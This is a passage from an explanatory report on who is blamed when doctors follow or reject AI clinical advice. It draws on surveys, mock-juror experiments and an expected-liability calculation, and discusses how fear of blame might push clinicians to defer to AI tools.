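Opinion is more divided when people can choose to share responsibility. *Radiologist burnout*, a January 2026 review, cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. The answers a survey offers can therefore affect its result. Shared CAIRE's actors gave their views on the clinician, the patient and the AI, but the results include none on the hospital or the manufacturer.

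*Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* (2026) surveyed 524 people, of whom 81.1% were very or extremely concerned that future doctors would rely on AI without questioning it. This seems to conflict with the judgments of the mock jurors, who were hardest on doctors who had questioned the AI. The difference may arise because the survey asked about doctors in general, while the jurors knew that the AI had been right and that a patient had suffered.

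### How expected blame could change overriding

A doctor who expects blame for rejecting an AI's advice has a reason to follow it even when she thinks it is wrong. Lawton and colleagues call this algorithmic deference. Unlike a doctor with automation bias, she doubts the advice but follows it to protect herself.

A simple calculation shows how this could work for a radiologist. Suppose she has looked at a flagged scan and sees nothing wrong. Let p be the chance that the flag is right after all, v the chance that a jury would side with the patient, L what losing the case would cost her, and k the cost, as she sees it, of ordering another scan. If she thinks only about her legal risk, she orders the scan when:

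p × v × L > k

The brain bleed experiment gives two values for v: 48.8% when jurors know about the false alarms and 72.9% when they don't. A radiologist who expects the lower figure might dismiss flags with up to a 2% chance of being right. If she expected the higher figure, she would dismiss only those with up to about a 1.3% chance, and more patients would have scans that she considers unnecessary. Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that this follow-up causes patients anxiety and discomfort and raises the cost of care for everyone. The calculation assumes that every missed bleed leads to a lawsuit, so the real effect is probably smaller.

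Deference would not always harm patients. Fear of blame does the most damage when it discourages clinicians whose overrides are usually right. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations, the clinician who wrongly rejected 5% of the correct ones left 77.5 errors in total. If fear of blame halved both her catch rate and her wrong overrides, the total would fall to about 64, because her overrides had caused more errors than they prevented. If she had wrongly rejected only 1%, the same change would raise the total from 39.5 to about 45.

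There is little evidence that deference happens. One doctor in Shared CAIRE felt "slightly under pressure" to start insulin and would otherwise have been more comfortable continuing with lifestyle changes. But the AI's advice in that scenario agreed with clinical guidance, so the pressure may have pushed the doctor towards the better choice. In the Turing survey, 54% of doctors felt confident about ignoring an AI recommendation they disagreed with. None of these studies tested whether the threat of blame changes how often doctors override an AI.

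Three researchers argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that current expectations of doctors are impossible to meet. Healthcare in Europe's *Who is to blame for errors of medical AI?* summarises their argument that doctors have to know when to trust AI and when to override it, without adequate laws to support them, and that this could lead to burnout and more errors. One of the researchers, Christopher Myers, described "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians", according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025). Medical Economics' *Are physicians responsible for AI errors?* (2025) calls the doctors' situation "no-win".

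The experiments on catching errors support the first part of this argument, since many clinicians could not tell good advice from bad. The experiments with mock jurors fit the idea of a no-win situation less well, because doctors who followed wrong advice got fairly good ratings, between 4.80 and 6.07 out of 7. A doctor who cares mainly about blame is safer giving standard care when the AI recommends it. The danger for patients is that she may do this even when she has good reason to think the AI is wrong.

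The *JAMA Health Forum* researchers want hospitals to use training and feedback to help doctors learn when to rely on AI. Lawton and colleagues want hospitals to state in writing that they don't expect clinicians to defer to an AI. Such a policy could reassure a doctor about her employer, but it wouldn't bind a jury. She would be better protected if the hospital also recorded why she rejected the AI's advice and how often the tool had been wrong in similar cases.

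Liability may also affect doctors indirectly. Tacconelli and colleagues point out that hospital policies, professional guidance and insurers' rules can pass the pressure on to doctors, who don't calculate how a jury would see each decision. If an insurer required a written justification for every override, busy doctors might override less often, even if they had never heard of these experiments.

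### Why courts might decide differently

Mock jurors read a short description of a case and answer alone, whereas jurors in a US trial hear experts for each side and discuss the case together. The chemotherapy and brain bleed experiments also left little doubt that the doctor's decision had caused the harm, which is often disputed in real cases. For example, a patient with septic shock who lost fingers after receiving norepinephrine might have lost them at a lower dose too.

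A trial would also give lawyers many chances to change how jurors see the AI. In the brain bleed case, a single sentence about false alarms shifted opinion by 24 points, more than the AI's correct flag had, and days of testimony could have a larger effect than either.

Real jurors may understand less than the participants whose answers counted. Tobia and colleagues excluded 693 of the 2,060 people who completed their study for failing comprehension questions. Including them gave similar results, but their failures suggest that even a one-page case about AI is hard for many people to understand.

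Hindsight probably carries over to real trials. *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, a 2016 review, quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin's observation that once someone points out an abnormality and jurors can see it, they find it hard to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it. An AI's mark on the image could have the same effect, and the miss could be even harder to excuse because the radiologist had the mark in front of her at the time.

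Tobia and colleagues argue that their findings matter even though most malpractice claims never reach a jury, because lawyers settle cases partly by guessing what a jury would do. That reasoning doesn't apply in England, where a judge normally decides a negligence claim without a jury. Support for the Shared CAIRE clinicians' expectation of blame therefore needs to come from English cases rather than American mock jurors.

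The agreement between the legal analysis and Shared CAIRE is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Lawton, Porter, Habli and several colleagues worked on both the "liability sink" paper and this study, and because clinicians who say they would be liable are saying what they expect the law to do. Records of settled claims would be a better test. An insurer could compare payments in cases where doctors rejected correct AI advice with payments in cases where they followed wrong advice, if hospitals had recorded what the AI recommended.
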